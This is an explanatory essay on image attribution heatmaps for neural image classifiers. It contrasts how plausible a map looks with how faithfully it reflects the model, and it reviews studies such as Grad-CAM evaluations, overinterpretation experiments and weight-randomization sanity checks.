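# Visual Plausibility and Faithfulness in Image Attribution Heatmaps

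## What a heatmap claims, and two ways to judge it

An attribution heatmap is a coloured layer over a photograph that marks which parts of it mattered to an image classifier. An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes in a picture and returns a label such as "greyhound" or "soup bowl". These networks contain millions of learned numbers, called weights, and nobody can read the reason for a label directly from them, so researchers have looked for ways to trace the label back to the pixels. Papers call the result a heatmap, saliency map, sensitivity map or pixel attribution map, with little difference in meaning. Engineers use these maps to find faults in classifiers and training data, and medical imaging researchers use them to check what a diagnostic classifier has picked up. However, a map can look sensible and still misrepresent the computation behind the label.

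The chapter *Saliency Maps* in Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* uses a photograph of a dog guarding a copy of the book as an example. VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, labels it "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The network computes a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$ from the pixel values $x$, and the class with the highest score wins. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. A heatmap for "greyhound" assigns each pixel $p$ a number $h_p$ that depends on the image and on the function that produced the score. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, write this as $h_p = \mathcal{H}(x, f, p)$, where $f$ is the class score function. Because each pixel has one number, the array can be displayed as a picture.

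Molnar ran three methods on the photograph. Two marked the dog and some areas around the book, while the third marked only the book. The network, photograph and label were the same each time, so the three maps cannot all be full accounts of the decision.

### Where the maps come from

The simplest method measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed by a tiny amount. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed this gradient, $\partial S_c/\partial x$, in a single backward pass. They took its largest absolute value across the colour channels as the pixel's importance.

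Other methods keep the backward pass and change its rules. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation discard negative values during the pass. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divides the score among the neurons of the layer below, broadly in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels, whose values then add up to the score. That sum alone does not guarantee a meaningful heatmap. Bach and colleagues construct a rule for a simple classifier that satisfies it but gives every pixel the same sign as the output, so no pixel could ever count against the label.

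*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of coarse grids that respond to different visual patterns. It weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the weighted grids together, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph.

Perturbation methods alter the image and run the classifier again, so they need no gradient. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of the image and recorded how the output changed.

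Raw gradient maps tend to look like static. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) moved an image along a path so short that its two ends look identical to a person, and plotted the gradient at one pixel. The network classified every image on the path correctly, but the gradient varied widely. Their explanation is that training rewards correct labels and does not require smooth derivatives. Samek and colleagues trace the roughness to the ReLU, a unit that outputs zero for any negative input. At each ReLU, the ordinary backward pass multiplies the signal by either zero or one, and deconvolution and LRP avoid this abrupt switch.

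The cleaner maps are clean for reasons that lie partly in the methods. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy and averages them,

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\big),$$

where $M_c$ is the raw gradient map, $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise and $n$ is the number of copies, beyond about 50 of which Smilkov and colleagues saw little further change. Grad-CAM on VGG-16 has only 14 by 14 cells to colour, so it could not show pixel-sized speckle if the network depended on it. An occlusion map can be no finer than the patch that does the covering.

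Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the noise in a heatmap may be faithful, since pixels that seem randomly scattered may be central to the model's decision. They argue for smoothing because the gradient changes so fast that its value at one point means less than its average over nearby points, but they present this as a conjecture with some support. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether such noise reflects real features of the model or only the limits of the method, and smooths it to make the heatmap easier to read.

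Researchers have nonetheless counted cleanness as a merit. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they judged maps by their "visual coherence", meaning that the highlights fall on the object and not on the background. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad more coherent than raw gradients or integrated gradients (a variant that sums gradients along a path from a reference image). Selvaraju and colleagues chose guided backpropagation over deconvolution to combine with Grad-CAM in part because it was less noisy. Simonyan and colleagues had already expected the important pixels to correspond to the object's location. That is a reasonable guess about a good classifier, but using it to judge maps assumes that the classifier relies on the object. If the classifier relies on the background instead, an accurate map would fail the test.

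### Plausibility and faithfulness

The terms "plausibility" and "faithfulness" come from research on language. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". They credit the distinction to Herman (2017) and to Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), and they note that the terms are not settled. Herman calls plausibility "persuasiveness", and other writers call faithfulness "fidelity" or "descriptive accuracy".

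A heatmap can be read as a testable claim that some parts of the input were more relevant to the decision than others. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, holds that the map should identify every region that substantially influences the output, and no other region. A map can therefore fail by missing a region that matters or by marking one that doesn't. Even a map that meets this requirement shows only locations. If it marks a dog's head, it doesn't show whether the network responded to the outline of the head or to the texture of the fur.

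Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who could tell whether it was right would already understand the model and would not need it. Nor should the tests use human labels of the correct evidence, because those labels record what the model should have done, and an explanation also has to work for the model's mistakes. An explanation's usefulness is also weak evidence that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept answers with the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

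A heatmap reduces a complicated function to one number per input part and treats the parts as if they contributed independently, though in a deep network they may not. It will be wrong somewhere, so Jacovi and Goldberg would grade how faithful it is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input, rather than call it faithful or not.

Selvaraju and colleagues had drawn a similar distinction four years earlier. In a section headed "Faithfulness vs. Interpretability", they define faithfulness as the ability to explain accurately the function that the model has learned, and they expect more faithful visualizations to be typically less interpretable. They reason that a completely faithful explanation would be a full description of the model, which nobody could take in. This argument concerns length and complexity, and it does not show that a map which fits a viewer's expectations must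 be less faithful than one which does not. Jacovi and Goldberg claim only that either property can occur without the other. On their view, a map's looks alone cannot show whether it is faithful, whereas a trade-off between looks and faithfulness would make a plausible-looking map suspect.

Selvaraju and colleagues described a trade-off, but reported that Grad-CAM did better on both counts. To measure faithfulness, they compared its maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs and found a rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 means the two methods rank the regions identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The correlation for guided backpropagation was 0.168. Grad-CAM agreed better with occlusion, but the agreement was still weak, and occlusion is itself an attribution method.

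### Numbers that measure plausibility

To judge interpretability, Selvaraju and colleagues relied partly on localization scores, which measure how well a map overlaps an object region drawn by a person. One version keeps the pixels above 15% of the map's maximum, puts a box around the largest connected piece, and compares it with a human-drawn box. Grad-CAM had an error of 56.5% on this test, against 61.1% for gradient maps of the same network. Another version, the pointing game, checks whether the map's brightest point lands on the object. Selvaraju and colleagues also counted a faint map as a hit when the class was absent from the picture, and reported a hit rate of 70.6% for Grad-CAM against 60.3% for a rival method.

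These figures measure plausibility, or how closely a map agrees with a human view of where the evidence ought to be. Because they are precise and repeatable, they are easy to mistake for measurements of the classifier, but the computation uses only a map and a human annotation. A person who traced the greyhound by hand, without ever running the network, would get full marks.

Samek and colleagues illustrate the difference between plausibility and faithfulness with a handwritten "3". A map that highlights the whole digit outlines it well but explains nothing, because the highlighted strokes do not distinguish a 3 from an 8 or a 9. The useful evidence includes the empty space on the left where an 8 would have a stroke, which is not part of the digit. The same difference arises in the work of Simonyan and colleagues, who suspected that their gradient maps might mark only the most distinctive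 part of an object. Before drawing a box, they used a colour segmentation algorithm to spread the marked area over the rest of the object. This suited the localization contest but moved the result away from what the gradient had marked.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that propose measures of explanation quality. In *Unifying VXAI*, they warn that scores based on human-annotated evidence tend to reflect plausibility. They add that a trivial map focused on the centre of the image can score well, and that these scores penalize a truthful map of a model with odd reasoning. Annotations can help assess faithfulness when the experimenter has designed the task so that the network's evidence is known in advance, but a box around the dog in an ordinary photograph does not show what evidence the network used.

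### A wrong map or a wrong classifier

Suppose a kennel club supplied most of the greyhound pictures in a training set, each with the club's watermark in a corner. One classifier trained on these pictures learns to respond to the narrow head, and another to the watermark. Both label the training pictures correctly. Each classifier can have an accurate or an inaccurate heatmap, which gives four cases.

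| The classifier responds to | The map marks | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the dog's head | the dog's head | yes | yes |
| the watermark | the dog's head | yes | no |
| the watermark | the watermark | no | yes |
| the dog's head | a bare patch of wall | no | no |

The pointing game would count the second-row map as a hit and the third-row map as a miss, although the third exposes the classifier's fault. A viewer who judges by appearance does no better, because a bad map can make a bad classifier look sound, as in the second row. If the viewer's expectation is correct, an odd-looking map shows that something has gone wrong, but not whether the fault is in the map or the classifier. Dembinsky and colleagues set out the same four cases and conclude that visual judgement leads to the right answer only when the model and the explanation are both correct. That conclusion slightly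 undervalues the third row, since finding watermarks is among the best uses of a heatmap. But a viewer who sees the watermark highlighted can blame the classifier only if there is separate reason to trust the map.

In a study by Selvaraju and colleagues, Grad-CAM maps suggested that a network was relying on gender, and the network's errors and later retraining supplied the evidence. The researchers had trained it to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search engine, and the maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. That alone could have been a quirk of Grad-CAM, but the network was also mistaking female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers then added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy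 on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

Molnar's greyhound example has no such evidence. He says the Grad-CAM map that marked only the book makes no sense. He may be right, but VGG-16 might have learned something about the objects that tend to appear next to dogs. One could start to test this by covering the book and measuring the "greyhound" score again, though the result could depend on what is used to cover it.

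*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of mammogram heatmaps, tests the heatmap and the classifier separately. To test the heatmap, it replaces the highest-ranked pixels with values interpolated from their neighbours, does the same with the lowest-ranked pixels, and takes the difference between the two drops in the classifier's score. This difference is zero for an uninformative map. To test the classifier without using the map, it fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue, measures the drop in score, and subtracts the average drop from filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere. A result above zero means that the classifier relies on the lesion more than on random tissue. If the map scores zero and the classifier scores well above it, the lesion mattered and the heatmap is at fault. If the map scores well above zero and the classifier scores zero, the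 heatmap may be accurate, and the classifier is relying on something other than the lesion.

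## Why an object-shaped map is weak evidence

Few people who look at a heatmap run a second test like the one in the mammogram audit. They have the photograph, the label and the map, and when the map covers the greyhound they conclude that the classifier recognized the greyhound. Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The map covers the object.
2. A map that misrepresented the classifier would probably not cover the object.
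3. A classifier that gets the label right probably takes its evidence from the object.
4. So the map shows what the classifier used.

Anyone can check the first step by looking at the map. The second step is a claim about explanation methods and the third is a claim about classifiers, and no single picture can establish either. The second step fails if unfaithful maps often look right, and the third fails if classifiers can reach correct labels from evidence that no person would choose.

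### How far a good-looking map should move a viewer

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on these two steps. Let $F$ mean that the map is faithful and $O$ that it looks object-shaped. Then

$$\frac{P(F\mid O)}{P(\neg F\mid O)}=\frac{P(F)}{P(\neg F)}\times\frac{P(O\mid F)}{P(O\mid \neg F)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the viewer's odds, before seeing the map, that it is faithful. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often faithful and unfaithful maps look object-shaped.

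In an invented example, a viewer starts with a probability of 0.50 that a map is faithful, and 70% of faithful maps look object-shaped, as do 60% of unfaithful ones. Seeing an object-shaped map then raises the probability only to about 0.54, because the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17. If just 5% of unfaithful maps looked object-shaped, the ratio would be 14 and the probability would rise to about 0.93. The viewer can't tell which case applies from the map, because it looks the same in both. Someone has to produce maps known to be unfaithful and count how many look object-shaped.

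The two rates also have different causes. A faithful map covers the object roughly when the classifier relies on the object, so the 0.7 depends on the classifier. The 0.6 depends on the attribution method, specifically on what its maps look like when they don't reflect the classifier. Even if a better classifier raised the first rate to 1, the ratio would reach only 1.67 and the probability about 0.63, as long as the second rate stayed at 0.6.

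### Unfaithful maps that look right

The second step is unreliable because an unfaithful map doesn't have to look like random speckle. It can get its object shape from the photograph alone. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) points out that an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines, would do well in the pointing game even though it doesn't use the classifier at all. Randomization tests, which scramble a network's weights and check whether the map changes, measure how far the maps from real methods are also independent of the network.

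A map can also look object-shaped because the method that made it learned from people. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns to explain a model's decisions by imitating explanations that people wrote. Its output will sound sensible because it imitates those explanations, but nothing in its training ties it to the model's reasoning. A heatmap method trained on hand-drawn object outlines would have the same problem. Nearly all its maps would look object-shaped, whether or not they were faithful, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

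### Classifiers that use evidence no person would choose

The third step assumes that a correct label needs sensible evidence. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, tested this by searching for the smallest part of a photograph on which a classifier would still give a confident label. They call this a sufficient input subset. It is a minimal set of pixels $S$ for which

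$$f_c(x_S)\ge\tau,$$

where $f_c$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$, $\tau$ is a chosen threshold, and $x_S$ is the image with every pixel outside $S$ replaced by the average value over the dataset. The search starts from the whole image and keeps masking whichever pixel lowers the confidence least.

Carter and colleagues began with CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes. On average, three kinds of convolutional network needed less than 5% of the pixels (about 50 of 1,024) to reach 99% confidence. The researchers then reduced every test image to the 5% of pixels that survived longest in the search. Networks trained on whole photographs classified these scattered pixels almost as accurately as the originals, and with slightly more confidence. With 5% of pixels picked at random, accuracy fell to chance.

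| Network | Whole images | Selected 5% | Random 5% | New networks trained on the selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% |

Four people averaged 19% accuracy on 100 of the reduced images, while people get about 94% on the full images. Carter and colleagues call it "overinterpretation" when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in regions with no meaningful content.

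The last column of the table shows that new networks trained only on the selected pixels did about as well on test images reduced in the same way. This is evidence that the original networks' confidence was not just an accident of never having seen a nearly blank image. Carter and colleagues conclude that the dots carry real statistical patterns in the benchmark.

This conclusion is less secure than it looks, because the positions of the selected pixels may reveal the label. The original network selected them to support its prediction, so a new network could learn to infer that prediction from their arrangement. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, found a similar effect in text. They studied systems in which one component highlights some words and a second component classifies the text from those words alone. They gave another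 network the pattern of highlighting without the words, and it predicted the system's decision better than chance. On a news dataset with four topics, it was right 35% to 42% of the time, depending on the system.

The pixel subsets also transferred poorly between networks. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, while a second ResNet18, trained on the same whole images, reached 25.8% on them. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that the images contain many usable patterns and each network learns its own. The result would also fit information about the label leaking through the choice of pixels. Under either explanation, networks trained on ordinary photographs gave confident, correct labels to dots that people could not recognize.

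For ImageNet, a benchmark with larger pictures and 1,000 classes, Carter and colleagues used a faster, gradient-based search. Inception v3, a standard network of the period, needed on average 9% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence. For a pizza, these sufficient pixels lay mostly on the rim of the plate and the table. For a giant panda they included the bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. Across 1,000 images, the sufficient pixels clustered near the borders, although the objects in ImageNet tend to be near the centre.

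Carter and colleagues infer that the network depends heavily on backgrounds. But part of the clustering may come from the search method, because the faster method also found subsets near the edges on CIFAR-10, where the slower one had found a different arrangement. An image can contain many sufficient subsets, and each search returns whichever one it reaches. The network may also have relied on something other than that subset when given the whole image. The experiment shows that sky can be enough for the network to predict "traffic light", but it doesn't show how much the traffic light itself contributed.

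Other researchers had already found, using other methods, that classifiers can rely on backgrounds and textures. Carter and colleagues survey that work, mentioning classifiers that fail when somebody pastes an object from one photograph into another, and classifiers that depend on source tags or the padding around a picture. They also cite Brendel and Bethge (2019), who found that networks trained on ImageNet can classify pictures that keep their texture but lose their overall shape, which people cannot do. Reliance on texture is especially hard to spot in a heatmap because the texture lies inside the object's outline.

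In an extreme test, Wang and Wang took networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, and altered each photograph imperceptibly to raise the network's score for the correct class. An untrained VGG-16 labelled 99.96% of the altered ImageNet photographs correctly, against 0.1% of the originals. A trained VGG-16 labelled 72.2% of the originals correctly. Grad-CAM maps of the trained network highlighted the objects clearly, while those of the untrained network looked poor. An accurate map of a network that has learned nothing about objects might well look poor, though a viewer would blame Grad-CAM. The test shows that a classifier can label a set of photographs almost perfectly without having learned anything about the objects in them. But Wang and Wang used the correct labels to alter the photographs, so the test is weak evidence of how often ordinary classifiers behave this way.

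These experiments tested convolutional networks from 2022 or earlier, so for a classifier in use now, the rate set at 0.7 in the invented example has to be measured on the classifier itself. Carter and colleagues found, for instance, that sufficient subsets were larger when they averaged the outputs of several networks or randomly dropped pixels during training and testing. People recognize larger subsets more easily, so these classifiers may rely on more sensible evidence.

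### Where people look

If people and classifiers used the same parts of a picture, a record of where people look would be a decent explanation of the classifier. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, using eye-tracking data on 144 ImageNet photographs from 18 classes, such as lion, harp and pizza. In one task, participants had named the object as quickly as they could, and in another, they had typed an explanation of the label, as if for a young child. The researchers blurred the recorded eye positions into maps and scored these as if they were explanations of two networks, ResNet-50 and Xception. They deleted regions in the order the map ranked them, 1% of the picture at a time, and recorded how the network's confidence changed. They also ran the test in reverse, restoring regions to a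 black image.

The human maps scored lower on faithfulness than maps from Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++. Liu and colleagues conclude that people attend to different features than these classifiers use. Human maps from the explanation task scored better than those from the naming task, and the researchers suggest that people explaining a label look at as much of the relevant evidence as they can. Both tests depend partly on how a network reacts to a damaged picture, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

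In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues built a method that learns to produce human-looking maps. It combines the same ingredients as Grad-CAM but has eight adjustable numbers, which control how it weights positive and negative values and how much it blurs them. Training sets these numbers so that the maps match the eye-tracking maps as closely as possible. With the classifiers unchanged, the maps became more human-looking, and their faithfulness fell slightly in most comparisons, though one score for Xception improved.

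The results were different for object detectors, which are networks that find and box each car or person in a street scene. Here the human maps were more faithful than the existing gradient-based maps in most comparisons, and the trained method improved both plausibility and faithfulness. It also scored best when Liu and colleagues applied the learned settings to a different set of photographs. They suggest that detectors may extract information much as people do. The existing maps were weak baselines, though, since Grad-CAM's maps of detectors highlighted many areas away from the targets.

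Even for detectors, an individual map's similarity to human attention was a poor guide to its faithfulness. Liu and colleagues measured the correlation between the two. On the insertion test, it was 0.18 for one detector and 0.09 for the other, so similarity accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in faithfulness. On the deletion test, neither detector's correlation differed reliably from zero.

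### The debate over plausibility as a criterion

Plausibility is still widely used to evaluate explanations. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) cites a review of 312 papers that introduced new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 that included a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, the most for any of the twelve criteria. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large models, lists plausibility and faithfulness as the two usual ways to evaluate an explanation.

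A classifier that labels dogs accurately has probably learned something about dogs, so it is reasonable to expect its map to highlight the dog. In the invented example, this accuracy is a reason to raise the 0.7. But the viewer knew about the accuracy before seeing the map. If accuracy is the reason for believing that the classifier looks at dogs, the map has added very little, and it still matters how often the method highlights dogs whether or not the classifier looks at them.

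The argument also does not justify scoring explanation methods by plausibility. Wang and Wang showed how such scores penalize a faithful map of a flawed model, using a classifier of handwritten digits simple enough that its exact workings are known. Each pixel's contribution to a class score is its value multiplied by a weight, and these products serve as the map. The maps had a hit rate of 100% in the pointing game. Wang and Wang then changed the weights on the top left corner pixel so that it contributed more than any other pixel to the score of every class. Because every score rose by the same amount, the labels did not change and accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The hit rate fell to 0%, although the maps were as exact as before. They failed because the corner lies outside the digit, not because the pixel raises every score equally. The latter would be a fair objection, since such a pixel plays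 no part in choosing a 7 over a 1, and a map of that choice should arguably leave it out.

According to Jin, Li and Hamarneh, training a classifier so that its maps fall on the regions people consider relevant may improve the classifier, but choosing the explanation method with the most plausible maps changes only the maps. They say the usual mistake is to treat explanation as another prediction task, with human answers as the ground truth.

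The second argument in favour is that an odd-looking map can expose a fault. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) gives a clinical version, in which doctors judge how plausible an explanation is in order to verify a decision and catch errors. The same invented figures partly support this argument. They assume that the classifier relies on the object in 70% of images, that half the maps are faithful, and that unfaithful maps cover the object 60% of the time whatever the classifier does. An odd map then raises the probability that the classifier is relying on something else from 0.30 to 0.60, which is worth investigating. An object-shaped map raises the probability that it relies on the object from 0.70 to 0.86. If only one map in five is faithful, the two results drop to 0.41 and 0.77.

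So a map's appearance can carry information about the classifier, but how much depends on how often the method is faithful, which viewers cannot judge from the map's appearance. The clinical paper therefore makes faithfulness a prerequisite. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reports a stricter view, that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable tests only the model's accuracy. If the map is unfaithful, the check may not test even that, because the viewer may be judging an artefact of the method.

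For doctors to catch errors in this way, plausible maps must also be more common when the classifier is right than when it is wrong. Jin, Li and Hamarneh prove what happens otherwise. Suppose a doctor accepts the classifier's answer with probability $q$, regardless of whether it is correct, and otherwise keeps their own. The accuracy of the pair is then

$$a_{\text{team}} = q\,a_{\text{AI}} + (1-q)\,a_{\text{human}},$$

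which always lies between the two separate accuracies. With a classifier at 90%, a doctor at 80% and $q=0.6$, the pair reaches 86%, and the hospital would do better to use the classifier alone. The proof assumes that the doctor either accepts the answer outright or ignores it, which is a simplification.

The evidence that plausibility tracks correctness is mixed. In earlier work on two medical imaging tasks, Jin, Li and Hamarneh found no statistical difference in plausibility between correct and incorrect predictions. In another study, of brain tumour grading, they found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the quality of the prediction. These correlations are too weak for a doctor to rely on in a single case, but they give defenders of plausibility some support.

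They also compared 16 explanation methods on the tumour task. The methods with more plausible maps on average also produced more "misleading explanations", meaning plausible maps for wrong predictions. This is partly true by definition, because a method that makes every map more plausible also does so when the classifier is wrong. They acknowledge that the methods also differed in faithfulness, and that they compared too few methods to separate the two effects. Even so, anyone who chooses a method because its maps look plausible should expect some of the most convincing maps to accompany wrong predictions.

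The remaining defence of plausibility is that people need explanations they can understand. Dembinsky and colleagues warn against confusing plausibility with faithfulness, but keep plausibility on their list of desirable properties because it makes explanations easier to accept and interpret. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) goes further and proposes favouring plausibility in context over exhaustive technical detail. Users in that study found even correct technical explanations unintelligible and asked for concrete examples from their own work in care. However, one expert in the study warned that a false explanation could be more deadly in medicine. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) calls for both properties, since a plausible but unfaithful explanation can deceive its user.

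Jacovi and Goldberg agree that faithfulness is not enough. In the two-part text systems they studied, the second component receives exactly the words that the first one highlights. The first component could decide on the label itself and signal it by highlighting words at the start of the text for one class and at the end for another. The highlights would count as a faithful explanation, but readers would learn nothing from them.

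Jacovi and Goldberg deny that more plausibility would help. In one of their examples, a system trained to imitate human highlighting reads a review of an interesting film about the history of Iran. The reviewer is disappointed only that the film is so short. The system calls the review negative because "Iran" was associated with negative reviews in its training data, but it highlights "disappointed" because people rarely give a country's name as their reason. A reader would take this for an innocent mistake about one word. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the reader wants to know how the system reached its decision, and that an explanation designed to persuade serves a different purpose.

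An explanation can also be easy to understand without matching what people expect. Jin, Li and Hamarneh imagine a classifier that tells bees from flies, with a heatmap that highlights the flower under the bee. The heatmap is puzzling on its own, but a caption that names the flower as the evidence shows a viewer how the classifier reached "bee". The viewer can then see that the classifier would probably also call a fly on a flower a bee. The captioned map would still get a low plausibility score, because people don't recognize bees by the flowers under them.

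## Maps that stay the same when the network is scrambled

The result of the invented example in the previous section depended on how often a map looks object-shaped when it does not reflect the classifier. One way to find out is to destroy what the classifier has learned and draw the map again. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this for several popular methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They reasoned that if the map stays the same, it cannot have depended on what was destroyed.

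The first comparison involves no scrambling and sets an edge detector's drawings of three photographs beside heatmaps of Inception v3. Some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to the drawings, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. An edge detector would draw a greyhound the same way whatever label the classifier gave the photograph. But the similarity proves little by itself, because a classifier might rely on outlines, and an accurate heatmap would then show them. Settling the question requires changing the classifier while keeping the photograph the same.

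### Scrambled weights and shuffled labels

In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced learned weights with random numbers. They started with the layer nearest the output of Inception v3 and worked back towards the input in 17 stages, drawing a new map after each. After the last stage, no learned weights remained. In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the rest intact. They also tested smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

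In the other test, the researchers shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7. They trained a network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training pictures. Such a network has memorized arbitrary answers and does no better than guessing on new pictures. They then compared its maps with those of a network of the same design trained on the true labels. If a map stays the same when the network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, they argue, it cannot explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses. They ran this test only on the two small datasets.

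"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses four measures to compare two maps numerically. The first is the rank correlation between their pixel scores, and the second is the same correlation after removing the plus and minus signs. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges.

| Method | Map of Inception v3 as the weights are scrambled | Verdict |
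|---|---|---|
| Gradient | changes | pass |
| Grad-CAM | changes | pass |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | outline persists, signs change | mixed |
| Guided backpropagation | no change | fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | no change | fail |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel, and seems to share guided backpropagation's fault of producing much the same map when the network is scrambled. In a medical example, the guided backpropagation map of a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with completely random weights.

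Grad-CAM's pass is less clear than the table suggests. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed near the top of the range, as did the SSIM of the two methods that failed, so its pass must rest on other evidence. SmoothGrad is also hard to classify. Its maps changed substantially when the labels were shuffled, but according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), scrambling the weights turns the maps into something like the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise.

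The test with shuffled labels produced broadly similar results. Raw gradient maps changed a lot, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly this time, but they still marked most of the digit as positive evidence for a label the network had only memorized, so an analyst who saw only these maps could easily have accepted them.

### The bird that survives

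Integrated gradients gave mixed results. In a test photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's outline remained recognizable in the map after several stages of scrambling. The rank correlation that ignored signs also stayed high, but the correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The map therefore preserved the locations of the large scores but not which pixels counted for the label and which against it.

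The formula shows how both can happen. For a photograph $x$ and a reference image $\bar{x}$, usually black, integrated gradients computes

$$E_{\mathrm{IG}}(x)=(x-\bar{x})\odot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x})\big)}{\partial x}\,d\alpha,$$

where $S$ is the class score and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The integral depends on the network, but the factor in front of it is the photograph. Suppose scrambling turns the integral into random numbers of either sign. A pixel that differs strongly from the reference will still tend to get a large score, and a pixel equal to the reference will get exactly zero. Only the sign becomes a coin toss. On MNIST, where the background is zero, the map is blank outside the digit for any network whatever.

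The simplest classifier, a weighted sum $S(x)=w\cdot x$, shows the same effect. Its gradient is $w$, so random weights produce a map of white noise. Integrated gradients gives $(x-\bar{x})\odot w$, which with random weights is a noisy copy of the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues also multiplied a fixed picture by random vectors in place of gradients, and they report that the picture's structure dominated the product, especially when much of the picture was zero. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, confirmed the effect with further measures. They found that the multiplication carries the input's patterns into the map and makes the results similar whatever the weights are. They also found that the conclusions for images do not apply directly to text.

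Whether integrated gradients fails depends on what counts as the explanation. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied to an early version of the study in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, showing that the method passes if the signs are kept. Under each map of a progressively scrambled network, they printed the sum of its scores, which approximates the difference between the class scores of the picture and the black reference. Adebayo and colleagues, who rescaled every map to run from −1 to 1, accept that rescaling hides the sum but contend that it doesn't change how people perceive the map. Both sides seem right, because the scores change as the network is scrambled, but a viewer who looks for the shape of a bird in an unsigned heatmap will find one whether or not the network has been scrambled.

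### Edges from a single random filter

Multiplication by the photograph cannot be the whole story, because some methods that never multiply by it also produce outlines. Adebayo and colleagues traced one cause in a network small enough to work out by hand. It slides a single 3 × 3 filter $w$ over a grey image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest:

$$l(x)=\sum_{i,j}\sigma\big((w*x)_{ij}\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\max(t,0).$$

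Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's response is positive and 0 where it is negative. Changing the pixel $x_{ij}$ affects only the nine responses whose windows contain it, and each passes the change on only if it is switched on. So, away from the border,

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}.$$

The pixel's brightness no longer appears in the gradient, which depends only on which of the nine nearby responses are on. There are at most $2^9=512$ such patterns. Within an evenly lit area, every response has the same sign, so the gradient is the same at every pixel. Near an edge, some responses switch off while their neighbours stay on, which changes the gradient and makes the edge appear in the map.

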